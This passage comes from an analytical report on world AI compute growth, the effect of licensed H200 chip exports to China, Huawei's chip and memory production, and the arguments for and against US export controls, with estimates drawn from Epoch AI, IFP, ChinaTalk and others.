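| 2025 | 13.3 | 2.6× | 20 | 3.0× |
| 2026 (assumed) | 33 | 2.5× | 53 | 2.7× |
| 2027 (assumed) | 83 | 2.5× | 137 | 2.6× |

The stock grew faster than additions in 2025 because it was still small compared with a year's sales. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, the stock will gradually come to grow at the same rate. If both grow 2.5 times a year, about 60 percent of the world's AI compute will be less than a year old.

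The latest measurement fits this pattern. According to an entry of 18 November 2026 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compute capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. Epoch also found some evidence that growth in additions was slowing further, but the evidence was not statistically significant. Any slowdown may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin chips by July. Its Vera Rubin systems brought in $20 billion the following quarter, according to Tom's Hardware.

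### Better chips and more chips

The compute added each year grows because new chips are faster and companies buy more of them. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that chip speed doubles every 1.43 years, which is growth of about 62 percent a year. If compute sold grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and the average chip gets 1.62 times faster, the number of chips sold must grow by about 54 percent a year (2.5 ÷ 1.62 = 1.54). Chip speed and the number of chips sold then contribute about equally to the growth.

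This split is rough, because Del Sozzo and colleagues measured two decades of Nvidia releases, not the mix of chips that customers bought after 2024. Google's TPU shipments recently grew through both more chips and faster chips. Epoch estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that the total compute shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, so the average chip was about 20 percent faster. The third-quarter shipments had twice the computing power of a million H200s.

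The argument that chips improve too fast for exports to matter covers only gains in chip speed. If chips improve by 62 percent a year, a new chip does 4.3 times the work of a three-year-old one, so the old chip still does nearly a quarter as much. But if the stock triples every year, it is 27 times as large after three years. Much of an exported chip's loss of importance therefore depends on other companies continuing to buy more chips every year.

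Those purchases depend on money as well as factories. According to Epoch, the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, and chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. Together, these rates imply that compute purchases grow about 2.2-fold a year. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1 percent of the world economy, and Epoch says the rapid growth in spending is not guaranteed to continue.

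If spending stayed at its 2026 level and only cost-effectiveness improved, annual additions would rise from 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 43 million in 2027. The stock would still grow by about 80 percent in 2027 and just under 60 percent in 2028. Exports would keep losing importance, but more slowly.

How fast an old chip falls behind also depends on the work it does. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory size and bandwidth (how fast a chip can read its memory) doubled only about every 3.3 to 3.4 years, a growth rate of about 23 percent a year. Inference often depends more on bandwidth than on arithmetic speed. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that an H200 offers about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as a B300.

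However, the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for 8-bit compute. The first figure comes from Epoch's newer Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips. One likely reason for the difference is that Blackwells can work together in larger and faster networks than H200s usually do. IFP put the Blackwell advantage at up to five times on the inference work that suits them best, but found about equal performance on much of the rest. An H200 therefore loses value fastest for serving large numbers of agents.

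### The share of a single sale

A simple formula gives the weight of a sale over time:

Share after t years = (q ÷ S) ÷ gᵗ

Here q is the amount sold, S is the starting stock and g is the factor by which the stock grows each year. A million H200s is 6.7 percent of 15 million H100-equivalents. If the stock triples every year, that share falls to a third of its original size after one year and a ninth after two.

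| Yearly growth of the world stock | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.25% | 0.03% |
| 2.5× | 6.7% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.07% |
| 2× | 6.7% | 3.3% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 1.62× (faster chips, no growth in the number sold) | 6.7% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 1.5× | 6.7% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 0.9% |

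Starting from 20 million instead of 15 million lowers every figure by a quarter. Even if the world's compute grows only 1.5 times a year, a million H200s will make up less than 1 percent of it after five years. If transformative AI arrives in the 2030s, a single sale of this size in 2026 will have almost no effect on the world total then.

Delays cut the share in the same way. Roughly 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026, not yet installed. They would have equalled 3 percent of the world stock at the end of 2025, but they are only about 1.1 percent of the stock projected for the end of 2026.

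A small share can still be a lot of computing power. The percentages show how much the chips matter in a competition where everyone keeps buying more, but they are less informative about tasks that need a fixed amount of compute. A million H200s can run the same model in 2029 as in 2026, and software improvements may let them run a better one.

### Repeated sales

Export policy usually covers more than one sale, but even repeated sales lose importance if their size never changes. If the United States allowed a million H200s to go to China now and another million each year, the total sold would be two million after one year, three million after two and four million after three. If the stock starts at 15 million and triples annually, those totals would be 4.4 percent, 2.2 percent and 1 percent of it.

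But a policy may allow a fixed share of each year's additions instead of a fixed number of chips. Suppose Chinese companies receive 5 percent of all compute added each year, and both the additions and the stock grow by a factor of 2.5 a year. The exported chips make up 3 percent of the stock after one year, 4.2 percent after two and 4.7 percent after three. Their share approaches 5 percent and stays near it for as long as the policy lasts, because new deliveries make up for the shrinking share of older ones.

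To keep a fixed share of compute, the buyer must receive either a fast-growing number of old chips or newer chips as they appear. The cap in the January 2026 export rule doesn't guarantee either, because it depends on American purchases of the same product, and few American buyers still order H200s. But if the government went from permitting Hoppers to permitting Blackwells and later Rubins, keeping China a generation or two behind, China would keep close to a fixed share. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2035 could consider one shipment of H200s unimportant and still have reason to care about such a policy.

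### The same sale against China's stock

The share also depends on whose stock comes first in the comparison. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It added up four sources:

| Source of Chinese-accessible compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | about 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
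| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the compute that Chinese models would need, also came to about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk trusts its number only to within a factor of ten. The figures for smuggling and renting come from simulations with many assumed inputs. When news broke of a plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China, the central estimate of smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's own estimate of smuggling is somewhat higher.

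Other counts give smaller Chinese shares, mostly because they omit some sources of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of world compute at the end of 2025, counting legal purchases and Huawei's chips but not smuggled or rented ones. A later Epoch estimate, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, used customs records and Chinese production data to work out where chips ended up, and put China's share since 2022 at about 10 percent. ChinaTalk's figures give nearly the same results when the sources are added in steps. Legal purchases and Huawei's chips make up about 6 percent of the 20 million total. Adding smuggled chips and those from smaller Chinese designers raises the share to 9 percent, and including rented chips brings it to 14 percent.

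A million H200s would add 36 percent to a stock of 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The increase would be 56 percent at the low end of ChinaTalk's range and 21 percent at the high end.

ChinaTalk doesn't give yearly totals, but its figures and Epoch's allow a rough estimate for chips inside China. The combined stock of legally purchased, Huawei and smuggled chips grew by a factor of 2.4, from about 0.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to about 1.6 million a year later, while the world stock tripled. China's growth may have slowed since, because deliveries of H20s had ended and H200s were mostly waiting for permission, so the table includes slower rates.

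| Yearly growth of Chinese-accessible compute | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4× | 36% | 15% | 6% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| 2× | 36% | 18% | 9% | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| 1.5× | 36% | 24% | 16% | 11% | 4.7% |

If China's compute grows by half each year, a million H200s would still equal 11 percent of it after three years. By then they would make up about 0.4 percent of the world's compute if that stock grows 2.5-fold each year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

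The growth rate in this table partly depends on American policy. If controls on newer chips work, China's stock grows slowly, and the older chips it already has stay important for longer. If China can buy Blackwells and Rubins a few years later, its H200s soon become a small part of the total. A single sale allowed under otherwise strict controls can therefore matter for longer than the same sale under loose ones.

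A sale has a larger effect when compared with one year's new chips than with all installed chips. In December 2025, IFP estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much compute as China from chips made in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales could have reduced that lead to between 6.7 and 1.2 times, depending on Chinese demand and on how much American companies used Blackwell's 4-bit mode.

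### How long a chip stays useful

IFP found that developers have used each recent chip generation to train leading models for roughly four years on average. Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022, so at that average developers would train leading models on it through 2026. The H200 came out in March 2024 and might be used this way until 2028. An H200 that arrives in China at the end of 2026 would therefore have less than half of that period left.

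In December 2025, Hoppers still made up most of the chips in 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters (groups of linked chips that can work on one job), including the top seven. But IFP expected Hoppers to provide only slightly more than a third of the combined computing power of installed Hoppers and Blackwells by the end of that year. Older data from Epoch AI showed that a generation of Nvidia chips usually falls below half of Nvidia's total compute about four years after its introduction. Hoppers seem to have reached that point in a little over three years.

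Nvidia used to release a new chip generation every two or three years and now releases one roughly every year. IFP expects this to shorten the time developers use each generation for their leading models. The evidence is limited because the faster schedule began only with Blackwell. Developers may also skip generations, since moving a large training system to new hardware takes work.

A chip can stay in service for years after its owner stops using it for frontier training. The owner can still use it for experiments, smaller models or inference. H100 rents rose in 2026, which shows that customers still wanted a four-year-old design. Epoch says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though people disagree about the exact figure, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still running.

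Electricity gives American companies one reason to replace old chips early. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that chip speed rose much faster than power use, which doubled only about every 15 years, so performance per watt improved by roughly 55 percent a year. A data centre with no spare power can do more work by replacing its H200s with newer chips. A Chinese company that cannot buy newer chips has reason to keep its H200s until they fail.

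H200s are also still good value for buyers who can get them. IFP calculates that an H200 provides about 70 percent as much 8-bit computing power per dollar as a B300, and that an H200 training cluster costs about 50 percent more than an equally powerful B300 cluster. If developers learn to train well with 4-bit numbers, which H200s can't process directly, the H200's performance per dollar falls to about 20 percent of the B300's. But for Chinese buyers, Chinese chips are the more relevant comparison. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

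Retirements hardly affect the world count, because the stock grows by a factor of 2.5 each year and chips more than four years old make up less than 3 percent of it. If China's stock grows by a factor of only 1.5 each year, chips that old make up about 20 percent of it, and losses from wear and breakdowns become significant.

### Leading developers and training runs

A national total counts chips used for many kinds of work. Epoch AI estimated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. They use much of it to run cloud services for others, recommend videos or place advertisements.

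Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much the leading AI developers themselves had in use at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
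| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The OpenAI figure has the best support. OpenAI disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using the power needs of the chip models Nvidia was selling. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a second calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending, which gave 1.64 million. The Anthropic figure is weaker because it relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its own investors.

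Together the five had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of the 16 million that were probably running. A million H200s is small next to the world's stock, but nearly as much compute as Anthropic had at the time. All the compute accessible to Chinese companies came to only about 1.6 times OpenAI's. A Chinese developer that received most of a large shipment could match the late-2025 resources of a leading American competitor, but no company would come close if dozens shared the chips.

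Only part of a developer's compute trains models. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. If that pattern continued in 2025, final runs took less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. No comparable breakdown exists for Chinese developers, so the share of a million H200s that would go into training is uncertain.

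The largest training run for which Epoch lists a figure, that of xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If each chip runs at 40 percent of its theoretical 16-bit speed, such a run needs about 160,000 H100s for 90 days. A million H200s working together could complete it in about two weeks.

But Epoch also estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the world stock. At that rate, a leading run in 2027 would need 25 times as much compute as Grok 4 did and would take a million H200s about a year to complete. The chips' usefulness for matching the largest runs therefore falls faster than their share of world compute. Epoch doubts that training compute can grow this quickly for long, because the leading developers would eventually need most of the world's chips.

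Chips used for a single run must also be in one place or have very fast links between sites. Epoch AI found that the compute in the world's largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had about 81,000 in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, and Epoch projects 141,000 for early 2028. The largest site in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has roughly 14 times as much compute as Horinger. A million H200s could make up most of that difference if Chinese companies put nearly all of them in one data centre and found enough electricity to run them.

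## Estimates of Chinese chip production: would home-made chips replace the imports?

A million H200s would add a full million H100-equivalents to Chinese-accessible compute only if Chinese chipmakers kept producing as much as before. If the imports took customers from Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, and Huawei cut production in response, China would gain less. A formula like the one for world compute covers this case:

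Chinese change = q × (1 − s)

As before, q is the quantity exported, and s is the compute that Chinese chipmakers stop producing for each unit imported. Suppose a million H200s led Huawei to make 500,000 fewer Ascend 950s, its main new chip of 2026, which is about half as fast as an H100. China would lose about 250,000 H100-equivalents of domestic production, so s would be 0.25 and the net gain would be 750,000.

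There is not much Chinese production for imports to displace in any one year. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. Even in the unlikely case that importing a million H200s ended all of that production, China would still have a net gain equivalent to 120,000 H100s.

In 2026, s was probably close to zero, because Chinese makers seem to have been selling every chip they could make. The Russian outlet CNews, drawing on Reuters, reported in *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ за два месяца* (2026) that prices of Chinese AI chips had risen by 20 to 50 percent in two months. More expensive memory explains part of the rise, but customers kept ordering. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, reportedly planned to put at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in one data centre (Channel Insider, *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000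 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center*, 2026). That is half the 950DTs Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

If H200s could be imported freely, they would probably reduce Huawei's profits before they reduced its output. The 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, costs more than 110,000 yuan, or about $21,500 per H100-equivalent, while Chinese buyers reportedly ordered H200s at $27,000. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C does only 60 percent of the work of an H100. At that rate, the 910C and the H200 cost about the same for the same work. The 950DT is listed at more than 250,000 yuan, or about $74,000 per H100-equivalent. Huawei could cut that price a lot and still have reason to make the chip.

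### Logic chips from SMIC and TSMC

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes Huawei's processors on 7-nanometre-class lines, since US and allied controls keep the machines for finer circuits out of China. Large processors suffer most from an immature process. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of dies without one shrinks exponentially with their area:

Yield = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70 percent. The same defect rate would leave only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies usable. By the same formula, the yield would be about 18 percent for each of the two 665-square-millimetre dies in a 910C, and about 35 percent for the 400-square-millimetre dies in a 950. Epoch thinks this is why Huawei made the 950's dies smaller. According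 to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, the Center for a New American Security put SMIC's actual 7-nanometre yield at 26 percent in September 2026, compared with 90 percent at TSMC.

Huawei also had a large stock of dies from TSMC. The US cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, but Huawei placed orders through front companies, as Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* describes. It obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies this way, enough for about 1.4 to 1.5 million 910C chips. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues expected the stock to run out within nine months in SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (September 2025).

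Analysts disagree about how much SMIC contributed to Huawei's AI chips before the 950. The Council on Foreign Relations suggested that SMIC might have made few or none of the 910Cs. Patel and colleagues thought SMIC had ample capacity and could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced lines. The 950 is a better test of SMIC's capacity because it is a new design that relies much more on SMIC. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make about 1.07 million 950s in 2026, which would require about 2.1 million good dies, and most would have to come from SMIC.

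### High-bandwidth memory

Patel and colleagues estimated the supply of each input to find which would run out first, and concluded that memory would limit Huawei's output in 2026. Chinese companies had bought about 13 million stacks of HBM from abroad. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between Washington's announcement of memory controls in December 2024 and the date they took effect. A 910C uses eight stacks, so the stock was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use it up by the end of 2025.

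After that, Huawei would depend on CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory, which was only starting to make HBM. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910C chips. They therefore forecast that Huawei's output would fall from 805,000 chips in 2025 to about 300,000. They calculated that with unlimited memory Huawei could have made more than 5 million.

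Instead it rose. The market research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Baptista and Pan, in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Epoch's estimate for the whole year, which it built up from the memory available for each chip, shows where the forecast went wrong:

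| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The foreign stock lasted longer than Patel and colleagues expected, and Huawei built half its chips without standard HBM. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Huawei designed it for the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's question, which needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory access. Huawei calls the 950PR's memory a form of HBM, but Epoch infers from the chip's bandwidth and a picture of its layout that it is something slower.

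The forecast did better on Chinese-made HBM, though Epoch's estimate of 240,000 chips only weakly supports it, because Epoch took its figures for CXMT's capacity from SemiAnalysis. A 950DT also needs only four stacks, so those chips would contain about one million stacks, half the two million that Patel and colleagues expected. Even one million may be too many, since Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported in November that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT was in early production of HBM3E, the type used in the H200, with yields of 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK hynix.

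Epoch expects memory to limit Huawei less by 2028. It compared Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make from Chinese HBM alone. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so its output is about 200 times larger. By 2028, as CXMT expands, Nvidia has only 11 times as much HBM, but it gets 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte because its chips improve faster, so its output is still about 100 times larger. Huawei would then make around a million H100-equivalents a year from Chinese memory, the same as the hypothetical sale of H200s.

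Imports are more likely to displace Chinese chips once memory is plentiful, because a chipmaker limited by demand produces less when a competitor takes its customers. In Epoch's most optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. The value of s could be much higher for a sale that year than for the same sale in 2026.

### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

The Council on Foreign Relations multiplied the number of chips each company might make by the chips' TPP, using both companies' published plans. It deliberately chose high numbers for Huawei:

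| Year | Huawei chips (generous assumption) | Nvidia chips | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | about 5% |
| 2026 | 2 million | 6.75 million | about 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million | 10.1 million | about 2% |

The share falls even though Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, because Nvidia is moving to much faster chips. In the council's less generous scenario, Huawei makes half as many chips and its share drops to 1 percent by 2027.

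The assumption of 800,000 chips for 2025 turned out to be realistic. Patel and colleagues had already estimated 805,000 when the council described that number as twice the highest public estimate, and Epoch later estimated 800,000 too. For 2026, Epoch estimates 1.5 million chips, midway between the council's two scenarios. Those chips would have just under 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch's range.

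Neither comparison covers all of China's production. According to IDC, Huawei had 28 percent of accelerator shipments in China in the first half of 2026, and the next four Chinese designers together had 19 percent. The council argued that including other companies would make the comparison favour the United States even more, since Google alone makes far more compute than Huawei's Chinese competitors. That matters for who leads the world market, but s depends on whether Chinese buyers want more chips than Chinese makers can supply.

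Some estimates are higher. Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* cited a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that China's shipments of high-end AI chips would reach 5 million in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reported an earlier TrendForce projection that domestic suppliers would take about half the market. Together, these projections would imply roughly 2.5 million Chinese chips. IFP's October 2026 estimate covers all the compute that Chinese companies can use. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reported that IFP expects this compute to grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65 percent of the 2027 total on American-designed chips. The remaining 3.1 million would be more than three times the 904,000 that ChinaTalk attributed to Chinese designers in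 its own count.

### The Horinger data centre

Satellite pictures are another way to study Huawei's progress, since a large data centre is hard to hide. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put Huawei's Horinger site at 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

Epoch estimated the buildings' power capacity from the cooling equipment on and around them. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units indicate how much power the buildings can use. Epoch then used estimates of Huawei's sales, with an allowance for installation time, to work out which chips the buildings probably held. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* gives the result as about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. To check the power estimate, Epoch looked at the site's electrical substation, rated at 304 megawatts, and its backup generators, rated at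 230 megawatts. Both are in the same range as the 286 megawatts it had calculated for four buildings, three of which were running.

Epoch AI judged whether a building was in use by looking for blurred colours over its cooling fans, which appear when the blades move between exposures. It dated the first building's start to June 2025 and the third's to August 2026, and expected a fourth to start by the end of the year.

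Horinger probably holds less than a tenth of the chips Huawei made in 2024 and 2025, so it is weak evidence of total output. The count of its chips also relies on sales estimates, so it can't independently confirm them. The site does show that Huawei can run a large site on its own chips, and it suggests that chips are scarcer than electricity in China. Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much work per unit of power as Huawei's, so a Chinese site needs far more electricity for the same compute, yet Huawei is still adding buildings.

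### The case that controls speed up Chinese production

Nvidia and other critics of the controls accept that China has less compute when it can't buy American chips. They argue that the shortage makes Chinese production grow faster, so controls lower Chinese compute now and raise it later. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argued that Huawei has the people and the capital to expand and will invest more if Washington leaves it a larger market. It added that Huawei's phones and other devices are common across much of the world, so if its AI chips became nearly as good as America's, buyers abroad might choose Huawei for their data centres too. It therefore favoured selling China capable chips, though not the best ones.

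Customers pay for a chipmaker's research and new factories. Their large orders give the factories practice, which is how yields usually improve, and developers who use the chips every day find faults in the software. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch thinks that a shortage of Nvidia chips could make Chinese developers persist with Huawei's, and that their feedback could make Huawei's software competitive. Imports could therefore deprive Huawei of experience even in a year when it sells every chip it makes.

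Nvidia had a large commercial interest in lifting the controls, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, repeatedly said that they had forced the company to cede the Chinese market to Huawei. He also argued that China already had enough compute for leading models, because it could link many weaker chips and had cheap energy to run them. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replied that his figure for China's share of the world's "mainstream" chips mostly counted chips for cars and appliances, and that China could not make enough AI chips to link together.

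Supporters of the controls answer that Beijing reserves much of its market for Chinese chips whatever Washington does. China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips began in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls, according to an Asia Society commentary. Beijing has told new data-centre projects with state funding to use only domestic AI chips, and has pushed for domestic suppliers to meet up to 80 percent of demand. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing also limited H200 imports after Washington allowed them. If Beijing lets in only the chips that domestic makers can't supply, imports displace very few Chinese chips, and almost every imported H200 adds to Chinese compute.

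This reply is convincing on whether Beijing wanted self-sufficiency, but less so on how hard it would have pushed for it. Washington has allowed a chip, banned it and then allowed it again, which gives Beijing more reason to make Chinese buyers choose domestic chips.

The argument also applies to some controls better than others. A ban on finished chips gives Huawei customers, while controls on memory and chipmaking machines limit what it can sell them. A government could allow H200 sales and still block exports of the machines, or do the reverse.

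### What happened after each rule change

If controls speed up Chinese production, then output, yields and investment should grow faster after each tightening and slow after each loosening. If Beijing's plans drive production, they should follow much the same path either way. The record is patchy:

- **Chip controls of 2022 and 2023:** Huawei's purchases of chipmaking equipment went from nearly nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues. This fits the critics' prediction, but Huawei had lost its legal access to TSMC in 2020 and needed factories of its own anyway.
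- **Memory controls of December 2024:** Legal HBM imports stopped, and two years later Chinese production had replaced only a small part of them. A state fund launched in May 2024, before the controls, invested $2 billion in CXMT.
- **The H20 ban of April 2025:** Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, Nvidia's shipments to China fell by about 530,000 chips and Huawei's rose by up to 270,000. Much of that increase, however, came from TSMC dies and Korean memory that Huawei already had.
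- **The looser rules after July 2025:** Chinese investment did not visibly slow. In September 2026 Huawei said its next chip, the Ascend 960, would be ready three quarters early, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*. But few H200s had reached the mainland, so Chinese makers had hardly faced new competition.

The yield figures for SMIC and CXMT each come from a single date, so they can't show whether either company improved faster after a rule change. A better test would need many H200s to reach Chinese buyers while Beijing left those buyers free to choose. If Huawei's prices, orders and investment then fell, the critics would have good evidence.

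Even if refusing to sell China chips makes Huawei's output grow faster, the extra production takes years to make up for the missing imports. Suppose Huawei makes 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, and its output then grows by 40 percent a year if the United States sells China a million H200s in 2026. The table shows how much more Huawei would make in total if refusing the sale raised that growth rate. The growth rates are invented.

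| Growth without the sale | Extra output by end of 2028 | By end of 2029 | By end of 2030 | Year it passes one million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 170,000 | 440,000 | 950,000 | 2031 |
| 50% | 340,000 | 900,000 | 1,970,000 | 2030 |
| 60% | 700,000 | 1,890,000 | 4,280,000 | 2029 |

In all three cases, refusing the sale leaves China with less compute through 2028. If the sale were repeated every year, the break-even year would come later, unless the extra sales also slowed Huawei further. Whether the later gain matters depends on when transformative AI arrives.

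## Licensed sales to China: what was predicted and what happened

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US government approved the export of nearly 880,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. By November, only a few tens of thousands were known to have reached mainland China, mostly because the Chinese government would not let the rest in. Forecasts that H200 sales would greatly reduce America's lead in computing power were based on much larger deliveries.

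### The H20 and the B30A

The H20 sold well in China while both governments allowed it. In the quarter when the US government banned the chip, Nvidia still sold $4.6 billion worth and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia posts record sales, but China sanctions take a multibillion-dollar toll*. At the $11,500 per chip that IFP uses, that is about 400,000 H20s sold and about 217,000 undelivered. Because the H20 is much slower than the H100, these amount to only about 60,000 and 33,000 H100-equivalents.

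Washington reversed the ban in July 2025, but Chinese regulators then barred companies from buying the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, another slowed-down Nvidia chip. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) suggested that Beijing might be reserving the market for Huawei until Huawei had sold everything it could make, or holding out for a better American chip. Either way, IFP expected the restrictions to end soon or narrow, because China could not meet its own demand for chips.

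The better chip was the B30A, which Nvidia reportedly planned to build with one processor die instead of the B300's two, and four stacks of memory instead of eight. It would have had about half the B300's speed at about half the price. A Chinese company could have made up for the lower speed by buying twice as many chips. IFP estimated that a B30A training cluster would cost only about 20 percent more than an equally powerful B300 cluster.

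To estimate the effect of such sales, IFP assumed that American companies would make the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026, that Chinese chipmakers would make the equivalent of 167,000, and that US buyers would get three-quarters of the American chips that did not go to China. If China got no American chips, the United States would gain about 5.17 million B300-equivalents that year, 31 times as much as China. If Chinese companies smuggled in 4 percent of the American chips, the United States would gain 11 to 12 times as much as China. If they could buy B30As and took 26 percent of Nvidia's planned output, which matches China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls, the United States would gain 4 times as much. In the most aggressive scenario, in which other American companies also sold comparable chips to China, China would gain slightly more compute than the United States.

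In November 2025 the Trump administration decided not to allow sales of the B30A to China, so nobody learned whether Beijing would have accepted it. A month later the administration allowed sales of the H200.

### The terms for the H200

President Trump announced the decision on 8 December 2025, and on 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security published its rule on case-by-case review, which also covers AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Besides the clause on American supply and the volume limit, which caps shipments to China at half of those for use in the United States, Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) lists these conditions:

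- **Buyers:** Chinese customers must follow export-compliance procedures, which include screening.
- **Testing:** an independent party in the United States must check the chips' performance and security.
- **Tariff:** eligible chips that enter the United States on their way to China are subject to a 25 percent tariff.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the US government can charge the tariff only if the chip passes through the United States. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) described that route as part of the deal. At the reported price of $27,000, the tariff would be about $6,750 per chip.

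The volume limit is a percentage, so outside analysts had to estimate how many chips it would allow. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), assumed that American customers had bought a little under two million H200s and MI325Xs the year before. The limit would then be half of that, or about 890,000 chips, which is near the middle of IFP's range of 800,000 to one million.

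### The forecasts and their assumptions

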